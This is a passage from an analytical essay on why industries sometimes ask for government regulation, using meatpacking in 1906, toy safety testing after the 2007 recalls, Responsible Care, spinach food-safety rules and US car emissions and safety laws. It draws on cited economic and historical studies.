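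In *The Big Meat*, Newman (2018) argues that the packers blocked a hostile bill and then captured its replacement, which gave them more subsidised inspection and put new burdens on small competitors. In the later article he says that, contrary to Kolko, they never actively lobbied for a cartel enforced by the government. This later view fits the events of 1906 better than Kolko's account, because Beveridge wrote the bill and the packers were reacting to it while their sales were collapsing.

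Newman, a fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute, treats both inspection laws as cronyism. He tends to attribute reformers' behaviour to a desire for jobs and fame, and to give the packers' claims about safety the benefit of the doubt. For example, he writes that Mary McDowell, a Chicago settlement worker whose letter Roosevelt sent to Congress, had no qualms about attacking the packers. Yet in the Sunday Oregonian she credits them with improvements made two years earlier and calls one of Armour's workrooms a model.

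On the consumer-protection account, Congress acted because the public could not judge the safety of its food. Law and Libecap call the Meat Inspection Act the direct result of Sinclair's exposé. Their own study covers the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which Roosevelt signed the same day, and finds that consumer protection, business advantage and the ambitions of officials and journalists each explain part of its passage. The same mix of motives seems to explain the meat law. Reynolds and Neill had documented a real gap in inspection, and the scandal explains why Congress closed it that June. The packers' influence is clearest in who paid for inspection and what the can labels left out. Law and Libecap also found little evidence of widespread poisoning from dressed beef or canned food, so the law may have improved cleanliness and public confidence more than it reduced deaths.

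### The effect on small packers

The Act probably hurt small firms that sold across state lines. The big packers had more modern plants and needed fewer changes to meet the sanitary rules. In 1910 the meatpacker George McCarthy complained that smaller companies had to rebuild and to buy separate machines for jobs they had previously done on one. The Department of Agriculture also decided where to send its inspectors, and a firm it thought too small to justify one had to stop selling to other states.

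Newman reports that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, citing among other sources a trade journal's account of packers' testimony. But Kolko says that the number of companies in the industry rose by 52% between 1899 and 1909. Starting from the 1,080 firms that Newman counts in 1899, that increase would give about 1,640 in 1909. Both figures can be right if many small packers gave up interstate trade but kept selling within their own states, where the Act did not apply. Newman's figure is therefore weak evidence that the law put two-thirds of interstate packers out of business.

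His evidence on prices and profits is also doubtful. The industry claimed that the law added three to five cents to the price of a pound of meat. On a carcass yielding 500 pounds, even three cents a pound would come to $15. Inspection cost only eight cents, so nearly all of the increase would have to come from the cost of cleaner plants and condemned animals. Armour's profits did rise from 6% of the company's net worth in 1906 to over 9% in 1910, but 1906 was the year of the scandal, and starting there makes the rise look larger.

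The large packers never got a federal rule that covered all their domestic rivals. As late as 1944, federal inspection laws applied to only 68% of American meat output.

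## One maker's recall hurting a whole trade: toys after 2007

In 2007, recalls by a few American toy companies hurt others that had recalled nothing, much as the meat scandal of 1906 had hurt ranchers who had no say in how Chicago companies packed beef. Less than three months after the first large recall, the toy makers' trade association was asking for a federal law on safety testing.

Shared reputation does the most damage when buyers cannot check a product. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) points out that parents may notice a choking hazard while a child plays but can detect lead only with a test, and that lead's harm to a child's brain shows up later. News of lead in one company's toys therefore gives parents a reason to suspect other toys made in the same way. In 2007 nearly all infant and preschool toys sold in the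 United States came from China, as did 95% of recalled toys.

Brand names make it harder still to tell makers apart. Mattel owns Fisher-Price, and several companies make Thomas the Tank Engine toys under licence.

### From a recall to a request

On 13 June 2007 the toy company RC2 recalled 1.5 million wooden trains and accessories from its Thomas and Friends range because their paint contained too much lead. A month later the Toy Industry Association, which represented more than 500 producers and importers, took a delegation to Congress and proposed a testing programme that the industry would run itself. On 2 August Mattel, the world's largest toy maker, recalled 967,000 Fisher-Price toys, also because of lead paint. On 14 August it recalled about 19 million toys worldwide, most of them because small magnets could come loose.

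By then the Senate had a bill that would require independent testing of products for children aged five and under. The association went back to Washington to question whether the bill was necessary, "hoping to avoid a government-enforced system of oversight", according to Kidscreen's *TIA leads Chinese safety standards push* (2007). On 28 August its board changed course and endorsed a plan that included support for a federal requirement to test toys (the date is from Reliable Plant's *Toy industry and ANSI join for safety assurance effort*). The association announced this on 5 September, the day after Mattel's third recall in just over a month, as the Associated Press reported in *U.S. Toy Industry Backs Federal Testing Requirements*.

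The toy industry's association opposed a bill in August but supported mandatory testing in September, probably partly because it wanted to shape a law it could no longer stop. The industry also had a commercial reason to hurry, because roughly half of toy sales come at Christmas. MediaPost's *Toy Makers Propose Federal Oversight On Safety* reports that executives acknowledged wanting to reassure consumers.

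The change of position also cost the leading companies little, because they were already sending toys to independent laboratories, which both the industry's programme and the Senate bill would have required. A law added the government's authority and a way to compel companies that might ignore the association.

Mattel, which was responsible for the largest recalls, belonged to the association, so the request does not quite fit the picture of careful firms asking the government to restrain a careless one. Industry officials also admitted that leading companies' existing testing had not been enough.

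### Sales at Christmas 2007

Freedman and her co-authors studied how the recalls affected sales. They used data on infant and preschool toys from the market research company NPD, which estimated national sales from the purchases of a large consumer panel. The data covered 10,847 different toys from January 2005 to December 2007. Few individual toys sold often enough in the panel to study separately, so they grouped the toys into 203 lines, each consisting of one manufacturer's toys in one category, such as bath toys or preschool vehicles. They compared each line's unit sales in the last quarter of each year.

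Lines from manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25% fewer toys at Christmas 2007 than two years earlier. Among manufacturers that had recalls, lines without a recall sold about 6% more, and recalled lines sold about 30% less relative to their makers' other lines. Together, these estimates put recalled lines about 24% below their 2005 level, almost the same fall as for manufacturers with no recalls.

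The result suggests that large companies could make up some of their losses elsewhere. Mattel sold toys in every category, and many parents may not have known which brands it owned. A specialised company like Tomy lacked this protection. Tomy had no recalls, but preschool vehicles, the category that included the Thomas trains, made up about 90% of its infant and preschool sales. It sold 60% fewer toys than it had the Christmas before, although one company's bad year could have other causes.

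Only 13 of the lines had a recall in 2007, so the estimate for them is imprecise. The regression also gives small and large lines equal weight. Total unit sales fell by less, about 13% from the previous Christmas. The economists report a 58% fall for the Thomas trains, but this adjusts for sales in the first quarter, when RC2 sold more than twice as many as a year before. Without the adjustment, the fall was 11%.

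The data also cannot prove that the recalls caused the general decline, because every toy maker was exposed to the same news, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. A weak economy does not obviously explain the decline, since book sales were flat and video game sales rose by about 43%. In a Harris poll that October, a third of adults said they would buy fewer toys because of the recalls. But a government survey found that households spent more that Christmas on a broad category that included toys, games and craft materials. Some parents may have bought fewer but more expensive toys. Parents did not noticeably switch to toys made outside China, although 45% of those polled had said they would avoid Chinese ones.

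Freedman and colleagues published a revised version in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2012, which keeps the main finding that makers without recalls suffered large losses. In the working paper, they conclude that toy companies invest too little in safety from the industry's point of view, because a company that sells a dangerous toy bears only part of the loss. The two firms in the first section's example of a market worth preserving had the same problem.

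### What the association proposed and what Congress passed

The association wanted the law to make companies hire independent laboratories, but it did not want a broad federal inspection programme, according to *Toy Makers Seek Standards for U.S. Safety* (2007). It asked the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates industrial standards, to help work out the details of the laboratory requirement.

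ANSI's *Toy Safety Coordination Initiative Draft Program Recommendations* (2008) proposed requiring companies to assess the hazards of each design and having outside auditors rate the factories. A factory with poor controls would have each toy tested at least every three months, while one with advanced controls might need only one test a year. Certified toys could carry a seal. The committee rejected self-certification because it thought neither regulators nor consumers would trust it enough. The association expected to administer the scheme or choose who did. Congress was then considering letting the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for toys, designate an outside body to run such a programme.

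The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which became law in August 2008, also relied on outside laboratories, whose tests manufacturers and importers had to use to certify their products. But the association's plan was mostly to check toys against existing standards, while Congress made the standards stricter. The Act cut the limit for lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90. It set the first general limit on lead inside children's products, later lowered to 100 parts per million. It also restricted six phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, although the association maintained that phthalates were safe (Claims Journal (2008)). The Act covered products for children 12 and under, including clothes, books and bicycles, whereas the association had written its plan for toys.

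The association's president, Carter Keithley, nevertheless welcomed the Act in *Federal Law a Tribute to Participatory Government* (2008). Praise for a law that has already passed is weak evidence of industry support, but by then many of his members had little reason to resist the testing requirement. The Los Angeles Times' *Toy group approves safety plan* (2008) reported that Wal-Mart and Toys R Us had demanded independent tests from March 2008. With Target, those two chains sold almost 60% of the country's toys. A manufacturer that supplied either chain needed outside testing whatever Congress did, so it gained from a law that made its competitors test too. Legislators in 29 states had also introduced bills affecting toys, which gave the industry another reason to prefer a federal rule.

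### Mattel's own laboratories

The Act allowed a manufacturer to use its own laboratory if the CPSC agreed that the laboratory was "firewalled", meaning protected from the parent company's pressure. Mattel had "pushed hard" for this provision in Congress, according to Claims Journal (2009). The CPSC had to find that a firewalled laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory also had to report any attempt to influence its results and let employees report such attempts confidentially.

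In July 2009 four senior CPSC officials unanimously recommended approving seven Mattel laboratories in Mexico, China, Malaysia, Indonesia and California. The staff memorandum, Ewell's *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2009), describes a review of training records, manuals and organisation charts. The laboratories also needed accreditation from an outside body that re-examined them at least every two years. The CPSC approved all seven, and these were the first such approvals under the Act.

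In June Mattel had agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty for breaking the ban on lead paint, roughly a dollar for each of the more than two million toys in its 2007 lead recalls. Michael Green, an environmental health campaigner, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel* that the company most responsible for the problem now had a competitive advantage, because smaller companies had to pay independent laboratories. Mattel replied that its staff worked "feet away from our production lines", so they could test more toys than any other company.

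Mattel may well have been right about that, but its lobbying for the exception suggests it wanted more than equal costs for every company. Other manufacturers could apply for the exception too, and some did, but a laboratory makes financial sense only for a company with a great many toys to test.

### The cost to small makers

A laboratory charges about the same to test a design whether the maker sells fifty toys or half a million. The Handmade Toy Alliance (2010), a group of small makers and shops that formed in response to the Act, put the price of testing to the general toy standard at $200 to $350 per toy. A $350 test adds $7 to the cost of each toy in a batch of fifty, but less than a tenth of a cent in a batch of half a million.

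The laboratory also destroys the toys it tests. Jill Chuckas, who made children's accessories at home in Connecticut, gave the Senate an example in *Handmade Toy Alliance Testimony* (2010). John Greco of New Jersey sold a wooden aeroplane for $110. It needed no lead test because it had no paint or varnish, but one round of the other tests would have destroyed 12 planes, or $1,320 in sales, before he paid the laboratory. He stopped making toys. A couple who let children design their own cloth monsters online decided to close because every monster was a new design and would have needed its own test.

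The association's plan might have been just as hard on them. At the strictest testing frequency, a workshop making 1,000 copies of a toy for older children would have sent 48 a year to the laboratory, while a factory making 900,000 would have sent 72.

Small makers had few objections to the limits on lead. The alliance's founder told MPR News in *Some small toy makers not happy with new toy-safety law* (2008) that members supported the Act's standards "100 percent" but objected to how it enforced them. One maker had gone into business because of the Thomas recall. "We were sick of unsafe toys," she told The Christian Science Monitor in *A new law hurts small toy stores and toymakers*. She expected the law to put her out of business.

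By December 2010 the alliance had 592 member businesses. It asked Congress to exempt anyone making fewer than 10,000 units a year from outside testing but keep them under the same safety limits. The CPSC had already postponed some of the testing rules and begun letting makers rely on tests of the paint or parts they bought. In 2011 Congress passed an amendment that gave relief to "small batch" manufacturers. The CPSC's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations* later found that the relief had reduced their testing burden. However, many companies that the government ordinarily defines as small earned too much to qualify, and testing remained a significant cost for some of them.

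### Fewer lead recalls

The Consumer Federation of America counted 109 recalls of children's products for lead in 2007 and only one in 2017. It counted 107 toy recalls of all kinds in 2007 and 15 in 2017. Other counts for 2007 are lower. Freedman and her co-authors found 82 toy recalls, and the CPSC's acting head gave 61. But the fall in lead recalls from 109 to one is too large for differing definitions to explain. Weaker rules are also an unlikely explanation, because the lead limits became stricter over the decade.

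It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from mandatory testing. Toy recalls for lead had already dropped from 85 in 2008 to 14 in 2009, according to the CPSC chairman's speech *TIA International Toy Fair* (2010). Outside testing for lead paint was compulsory by then, but the agency had suspended the requirement for lead inside most products and for the general toy standard. The big retailers' own requirements and the fear of another recall probably contributed too.

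The chairman also told the toy makers that customs officers had seized more than $1 million worth of lead-contaminated toys in 2009. She said of the companies responsible that "their irresponsible actions are harming your reputation". The Act works best against such companies when an American importer must certify the toys or a large shop asks for the test results. A foreign seller who posts a cheap toy directly to a family may avoid both checks. The fall in recalls up to 2017 is poor evidence about toys that arrive this way, because a recall happens only if somebody finds the lead and a company will take the toy back.

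## Why voluntary codes break down and what follows

The toy trade's testing plan relied on outside laboratories and auditors, but other industries have adopted codes without such checks. Nash observes that American trade associations' environmental codes appeared only in industries that the public thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Companies in such industries badly need a better reputation, and if nobody checks whether members follow the code, a careless company can get one just by signing.

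Suppose ten firms sign a code. As in the first section's example, care costs 3 per unit and buyers would pay 4 more for a unit they knew to be careful. Buyers cannot tell members apart, so they pay every member the same premium, which is 4 times the share of members they believe are careful. If all ten take care, each gains 1 per unit. If one quietly stops, the premium falls only to 3.6, and that firm keeps all of it because it no longer pays the 3. Once three have stopped, the premium falls to 2.8, so the seven careful firms lose 0.2 per unit while the other three gain 2.8.

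*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this free riding and two related problems. The worst firms may be the most eager to join (adverse selection), and firms may make less effort after joining (moral hazard).

The seven careful firms can drop their precautions, leave the code or ask for a law that binds everybody. The other three like the code as it is and can cite it to oppose a proposed law. A failing code can therefore lead some members to ask for regulation while others use the code to resist it.

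### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' already poor opinion of the chemical industry got worse. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share with a favourable view fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls also found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so the companies shared a reputation.

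The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it the following year. The association wanted to improve the industry's image and expected stricter regulation after Bhopal, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Every member had to take part.

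The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One practice was to keep reducing waste, and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also restricted the penalties that competitors could agree to impose on one another.

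To test whether the code reduced pollution, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the code took effect. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these members owned about a third of the facilities.

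King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the smallest accidental spill of each that companies must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for a highly toxic substance such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated the normal emissions for a facility of each size and branch of the industry, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

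The firms that joined were larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals than the rest, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than other firms of their size and type. This fits the view that poor performers join to deflect criticism, although some may have joined to learn from cleaner companies.

After 1990, members improved their scores by 0.045 points a year less than non-members, a gap of about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They were therefore cautious about saying that the code made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster than other firms.

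Total emissions followed a similar pattern. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. From 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned campaigners' attention to companies outside it, but they did not test this.

King and Lenox's study has some weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that the test controlling for fixed differences depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They also distrust the production figures used to estimate the size of facilities in earlier years, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report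 the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. But their own study, which used better employment data and adjusted for the kinds of firms that join, also found no sign that membership reduced pollution. The code also covered accidents, for which the evidence from its early years is more favourable.

### Auditors with no limit to enforce

From 2005, the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required members to be certified by outside auditors, which should have made it harder for them to sign the code and then ignore it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of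 accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect.

These results do not rule out a small benefit, but there was good reason to expect little. The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. They did not require any particular level of emissions, so a heavily polluting plant could pass if its paperwork was in order. Independent inspection, the fifth of the six conditions, is of limited use unless the code or law sets a definite standard.

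Government regulation expanded despite Responsible Care. According to the 2013 paper, government rules covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. As the law came to cover more of these activities, membership did less to set a company apart. The association responded by revising the code. When it later supported a new federal chemicals law, it was mainly concerned about conflicting state laws.

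### Spinach

Fresh-produce growers also worked under voluntary guidance, but after a large food poisoning outbreak, one of their main trade associations asked for a binding rule.

In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published advice on keeping dangerous bacteria off fruit and vegetables. Large buyers often required their suppliers to follow it, but growers generally could not charge more for safer produce. The Pew Charitable Trusts cite a count of at least 713 outbreaks of illness linked to produce between 1990 and 2005. In April 2006 the industry issued more detailed guidelines for lettuce and other leafy greens.

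On 14 September 2006 the FDA told Americans not to eat bagged spinach because of an outbreak of *E. coli* O157:H7, and a day later it extended the warning to all fresh spinach. The outbreak made 204 people ill and killed three. Calvin (2007), in *Outbreak Linked to Spinach Forces Reassessment of Food Safety Practices*, traces it to a single load of about 1,000 pounds from a 2.8-acre field, at a time when Americans ate 680 million pounds of fresh spinach a year. Yet all US sales of fresh spinach stopped for five days, and growers in California's main spinach area could not sell theirs for another ten. Over the six months to late February 2007, sales of bagged spinach were 43% lower than a year earlier. Sales of bagged salads without spinach fell by 8%, partly because lettuce caused two smaller outbreaks that autumn.

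California's growers and shippers responded with a stronger code. Companies that handled leafy greens could choose whether to sign, but signatories had to buy California greens only from growers who followed set practices, such as testing well water monthly. The state's agriculture department supervised the scheme, and a charge of about two cents per 50 pounds paid for inspections. By April 2007 the signatories handled more than 99% of the state's leafy greens. But they could leave after a year, and the agreement did not cover imports or crops from other states.

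On 23 January 2007, two months before the California agreement took effect, the United Fresh Produce Association told its members that its board had voted unanimously for mandatory federal standards. In the letter, printed in Perishable Pundit's *United Calls For Mandatory, Federal, Uniform Food Safety Standards* (2007), the association wrote that the standards must cover all produce, domestic or imported, and "cannot depend upon marketing programs or voluntary certification". It was reacting to the failure of the older guidance and to the loss of customers, not to any failure of the California code.

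United Fresh's president, Tom Stenzel, acknowledged that the industry had long resisted federal regulation. In The Produce News' *Groups endorse mandatory safety standards for produce*, he said consumers "want an independent voice to check it". He also told Congress that the industry's standards were already sufficient and government oversight could not make produce safer, according to Produce Processing (2007). This suggests that United Fresh wanted a law mainly to reassure customers, as the meatpackers had wanted an official stamp. Some regulation also looked likely, since the FDA had raised the possibility of mandatory rules, California legislators were calling for them and Congress had scheduled hearings.

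The outbreak was only partly a case of careful firms suffering for a careless one. The grower had not hired an outside auditor before the 2006 season. But Natural Selection Foods, which packed the spinach, was a large company with a food safety programme. Perishable Pundit supported the association's request but doubted that a law would have prevented the outbreak, because any federal standard in force in 2006 would probably have been weaker than the one the company already followed.

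The industry also disagreed about who should write the rules. The Western Growers Association, which had led the California effort, planned to extend the industry's own system through a federal marketing order. Calvin writes that California's producers were considering national rules both to protect their competitive position (the levelling motive) and to keep outbreaks elsewhere from frightening their customers again (shared reputation).

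Stenzel hoped for finished FDA rules by January 2009. Later that year, he was still urging Congress to require standards for particular crops (Quality Assurance Magazine, *United Fresh President Testifies on Key Food Safety Legislation*, 2009). Congress passed the Food Safety Modernization Act in December 2010, and it became law the next month. The Congressional Research Service (2011) called it the largest expansion of the FDA's food safety authority since the 1930s. The act required the agency to set safety standards for growing produce.

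By then senators had added an exemption for some small farms, and United Fresh called the result a "bittersweet moment, with a job only partially done", according to Food Safety News (2010). The National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition, which had helped negotiate the exemption, said it was "disturbed" that agribusiness groups opposed the Senate's bill. Small farms had reason to fear a law without an exemption. One grower told a federal advisory committee that Ohio had gone from 100 cider producers to 10 after an earlier federal rule on juice.

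The large growers may have wanted to burden these competitors. But United Fresh had insisted on the same standards for all produce in its first letter, long before anyone drafted the exemption, and an outbreak from a small farm could hurt every grower's sales. That consistency makes its objection more credible. Nair reports in *Produce Safety* that produce outbreaks have continued since the Act and caused hundreds of illnesses, so the law has not solved the problem.

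### The nuclear operators' institute

Nuclear power companies have a code with a better reputation. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite a study by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

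The nuclear companies had several advantages over the chemical companies. There were fewer of them, so a member that neglected safety was easier to notice. Government regulation also limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a cheaper rival. Most importantly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could punish a company that ignored the institute. The institute has twice shown the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

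King makes the same point about voluntary codes in general in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, writing that effective ones use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. The nuclear institute relied on a regulator that already had power over every member, so it is not a good example of a code replacing law. Its effect is also hard to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when nearly every firm in an industry joins a code at the same time, researchers have no outsiders to compare them with.

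### Codes that delay a law

A code can be politically useful to an industry even if it does little for safety. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested experimentally how American voters, environmental activists and government officials respond when companies limit their own pollution. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

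That last result may help explain why trade associations are slow to expel members. An association that wants to avoid a law needs as many members as possible, and strict penalties might drive some out. However, the experiments measured what people wanted, not whether legislatures dropped bills. A voluntary programme could also help the case for a law by showing that a remedy is affordable.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, finds that letting firms regulate themselves saves the government some of the expense of running a regulatory system but also causes delay.

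When a code fails, what its members do next depends largely on what they wanted from it. The chemical companies had hoped to avoid stricter regulation, so they had little reason to ask for a law when their code did not work. The produce growers needed to regain customers' trust, and a federal standard could help. If members want to avoid stricter regulation more than they want customers' trust, the demand for a binding rule will probably have to come from outside the industry.

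It also matters whether anyone notices the failure. Contaminated spinach put people in hospital, and investigators named the product within days. King and Lenox needed ten years of data to show that Responsible Care's members were not cleaning up faster than other companies. They had the data only because federal law required factories to report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

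## Conflicting state laws and the demand for one federal standard: cars and chemicals

The companies behind Responsible Care had hoped it would keep regulators away, but by the 2010s they were lobbying Congress for a stronger chemicals law. State legislatures had begun to ban particular chemicals under differing rules, and a federal law could stop them from doing so. American car makers had gone to Congress for much the same reason in the 1960s. *Timing and form of federal regulation* calls this "defensive preemption".

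### What a patchwork costs

Suppose a car maker sells 100,000 cars a year in each of four states. Each version it builds to meet a legal standard costs $30 million a year to design, test and stock, not counting the parts the law requires. If the four states write incompatible rules, the maker has to build four versions.

| Legal situation | Versions | Parts per car | Total cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
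| No rules | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| One mild federal rule | 1 | $50 | $50 million |
| One strict federal rule, with preemption | 1 | $200 | $110 million |
| Four incompatible state rules | 4 | $100 | $160 million |
| Strict federal rule plus the four state rules | 4 | $200 | $200 million |

The maker would prefer to have no rules. But once all four states have passed laws, a strict federal rule saves it $50 million a year, even though the parts cost twice as much. It would accept a federal rule over the four state laws as long as the required parts cost no more than $325 per car.

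That saving depends on preemption. If the states keep their own rules, the maker still has to build four versions and also fit the more expensive parts, so the federal rule costs it another $40 million. It would therefore support the strict bill with a preemption clause and oppose the same bill without one.

A maker a tenth of the size would suffer more from the patchwork, because a design costs the same no matter how many cars are sold. Four sets of rules would cost the small maker $3,100 a car, compared with $400 for the large one. A single strict rule would cut the small maker's cost to $950. Large and small companies can therefore agree on preemption even when they disagree about the federal rule itself, as with toy testing.

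The calculation changes if the states' rules differ only in strictness. Suppose the strictest state requires $180 of parts per car, and a car that meets its rule is legal in the other three. The maker can then sell one car everywhere, at a compliance cost of $102 million a year. A mild federal rule that replaced all four state laws would cut this cost to $50 million, entirely through cheaper parts. Such a maker may complain about a patchwork of state laws, but a federal standard would benefit it only if it were weaker than the strictest state's rule.

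### Ford tries to sell safety

Before the states regulated car design, Ford tried to compete on safety. It gave all its 1956 cars stronger door latches, a safer mirror and a steering wheel that would collapse slowly against the driver's chest. It sold seat belts and interior padding as options, at cost. Ford also raised its advertising budget by 30%, to almost $22 million, and set aside a third of it to promote safety.

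General Motors (GM) had said it would not offer belts, but by late autumn it was offering them too. But Chevrolet, GM's cheapest make, was outselling Ford, and in January 1956 Ford's senior managers told their publicists to go back to promoting styling and performance. Ford kept the safety equipment but added nothing new the following year. Many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell", according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a note on one of the advertisements by The Henry Ford, a museum.

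Ronan disputes this in *Seat Belts* (1979), a history written for the federal transport department. Ford's factory sales of cars fell 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell 26.6%, and Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Buyers ordered padding on 45% of that year's Fords, compared with 25% for automatic transmission in its first year. By Ford's account, one buyer in seven ordered belts, and its suppliers could not keep up.

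The campaign did not ruin Ford, but these figures don't show that safety could have sold more cars than styling. About six in seven buyers didn't buy seat belts even at cost price, and only 14% of Ford's customers named safety as their main reason for choosing the car. GM had also restyled its Chevrolets that year while Ford had barely changed its cars, so the totals don't show how Ford would have done without the campaign.

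Customers also had trouble judging what they were buying. Consumers Union, a product-testing group, bought 39 brands of seat belt in early 1956 and found that two-thirds failed minimum standards. The Automobile Manufacturers Association, which Ronan describes as dominated by GM, had helped stop an outside body from writing a common standard for them.

Ronan repeats an account by Ralph Nader, the safety advocate, that GM executives pressed Ford to end its safety campaign because talk of crashes would put people off cars in general. If the account is true, GM was worried about the whole industry's reputation, though here the threat came from a rival's precautions.

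Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, had warned colleagues that the government would step in if the industry did not. But Ford did not ask for a law. It did not need one, because it could stop advertising safety when the ads seemed to reduce sales. The early calls for regulation came from doctors. In November 1955 a delegate to the American Medical Association proposed federal safety standards for cars.

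### Smog and the first emissions laws

Los Angeles had its first severe smog in 1943, and within a decade the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit had linked it to unburned fuel from cars. In 1953 a county official, Kenneth Hahn, began writing to the car companies to ask what they would do about the smog. A GM engineer replied that, as far as the company knew, no other community had this complaint. *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's timeline of early emissions control, quotes the correspondence.

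In 1955 the carmakers agreed to share their smog research royalty-free. In January 1958 a committee of their trade association endorsed "a single announcement and uniform adoption date" for any smog device, so that no company could gain publicity at the others' expense. GM and Chrysler felt that Ford had just done this by publicising its work on catalysts.

Such an agreement means that no maker has to pay for a device while its rivals sell cars without one, but it also removes any reason to hurry. Three months later a GM vice-president told Hahn that "the solution cannot be ordered by legislation". The Justice Department sued the makers in 1969 for conspiring to delay smog controls, and they settled without admitting that they had done so.

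California got around the agreement by giving other companies a reason to invent the devices. A 1960 law made exhaust controls mandatory once a state board had approved two of them. The car makers said they could not be ready before the 1967 models, but in 1964 the board approved four devices from independent manufacturers. The car makers then announced that they could equip their 1966 models themselves.

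By this time other states, including New York, were considering their own standards. The legal scholars Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued in 1985 that carmakers stopped opposing federal emissions law because they preferred national limits to a series of inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws. The scholars give the same explanation for the soft coal industry's support for federal air pollution law.

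Congress authorised national emissions standards for new cars in 1965, and the first ones, for the 1968 models, closely followed California's. The 1965 law did not expressly displace state standards, so carmakers had accepted federal regulation without getting the protection they wanted from differing state standards. The Air Quality Act of 1967 gave them most of that protection by barring every state except California from setting its own emissions standards for new cars.

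Automakers had wanted no exception for California. Congress made one because the state had unusually bad smog and had already acted, and some members saw it as "a unique laboratory" for new controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver*. Currie (1970), in *Motor Vehicle Air Pollution*, called the preemption clause "misguided" because it stopped the other states from doing even the little they could about car exhaust.

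The carmakers' conduct in 1970 supports the view that they had wanted preemption more than cleaner cars. That year's Clean Air Act amendments required cuts of about 90% in the main exhaust pollutants. Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, spoke for the bill, arguing that individual buyers would not pay more for a cleaner car and so the government had to shape the market. Johnson, in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, says Myers presented himself as a spokesman for industry. But the industry lobbied hard against the bill, according to *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)*, an encyclopedia entry. The carmakers already had preemption by then, so they had nothing to gain from a stricter federal standard.

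Demand for national rules may also have come from states. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (2014) argues that federal pollution laws passed once enough industrialised states wanted to shift part of the cost of cleaning up to less developed ones. Its evidence is stronger for water than for cars. Great Lakes governors, for example, successfully lobbied for federal money to build sewage works. Still, the argument is a reason not to credit the 1960s laws to industry alone.

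### From the Safety Act to the air bag

States also acted first on seat belts. Wisconsin required them in the front seats of new cars starting with the 1962 models, and other states followed. Carmakers responded by making front belts standard, but they did not ask for a federal safety law.

The carmakers changed their position in the spring of 1966, after a scandal. Nader had attacked the industry in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and GM had hired detectives to investigate him. In March GM's president apologised at a Senate hearing. In April the carmakers' association offered Congress voluntary standards, but within weeks the association accepted compulsory ones. The Senate passed its bill in June by 76 votes to none.

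The scandal explains the timing better than the state laws do, because states had been passing seat belt laws for five years without prompting carmakers to seek a federal law. But the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act did give carmakers uniform rules. Once a federal standard covered some aspect of a car's performance, a state could not keep a different standard for it, except for vehicles the state bought for its own use. Under the Act, meeting a federal standard did not free a company from liability in court.

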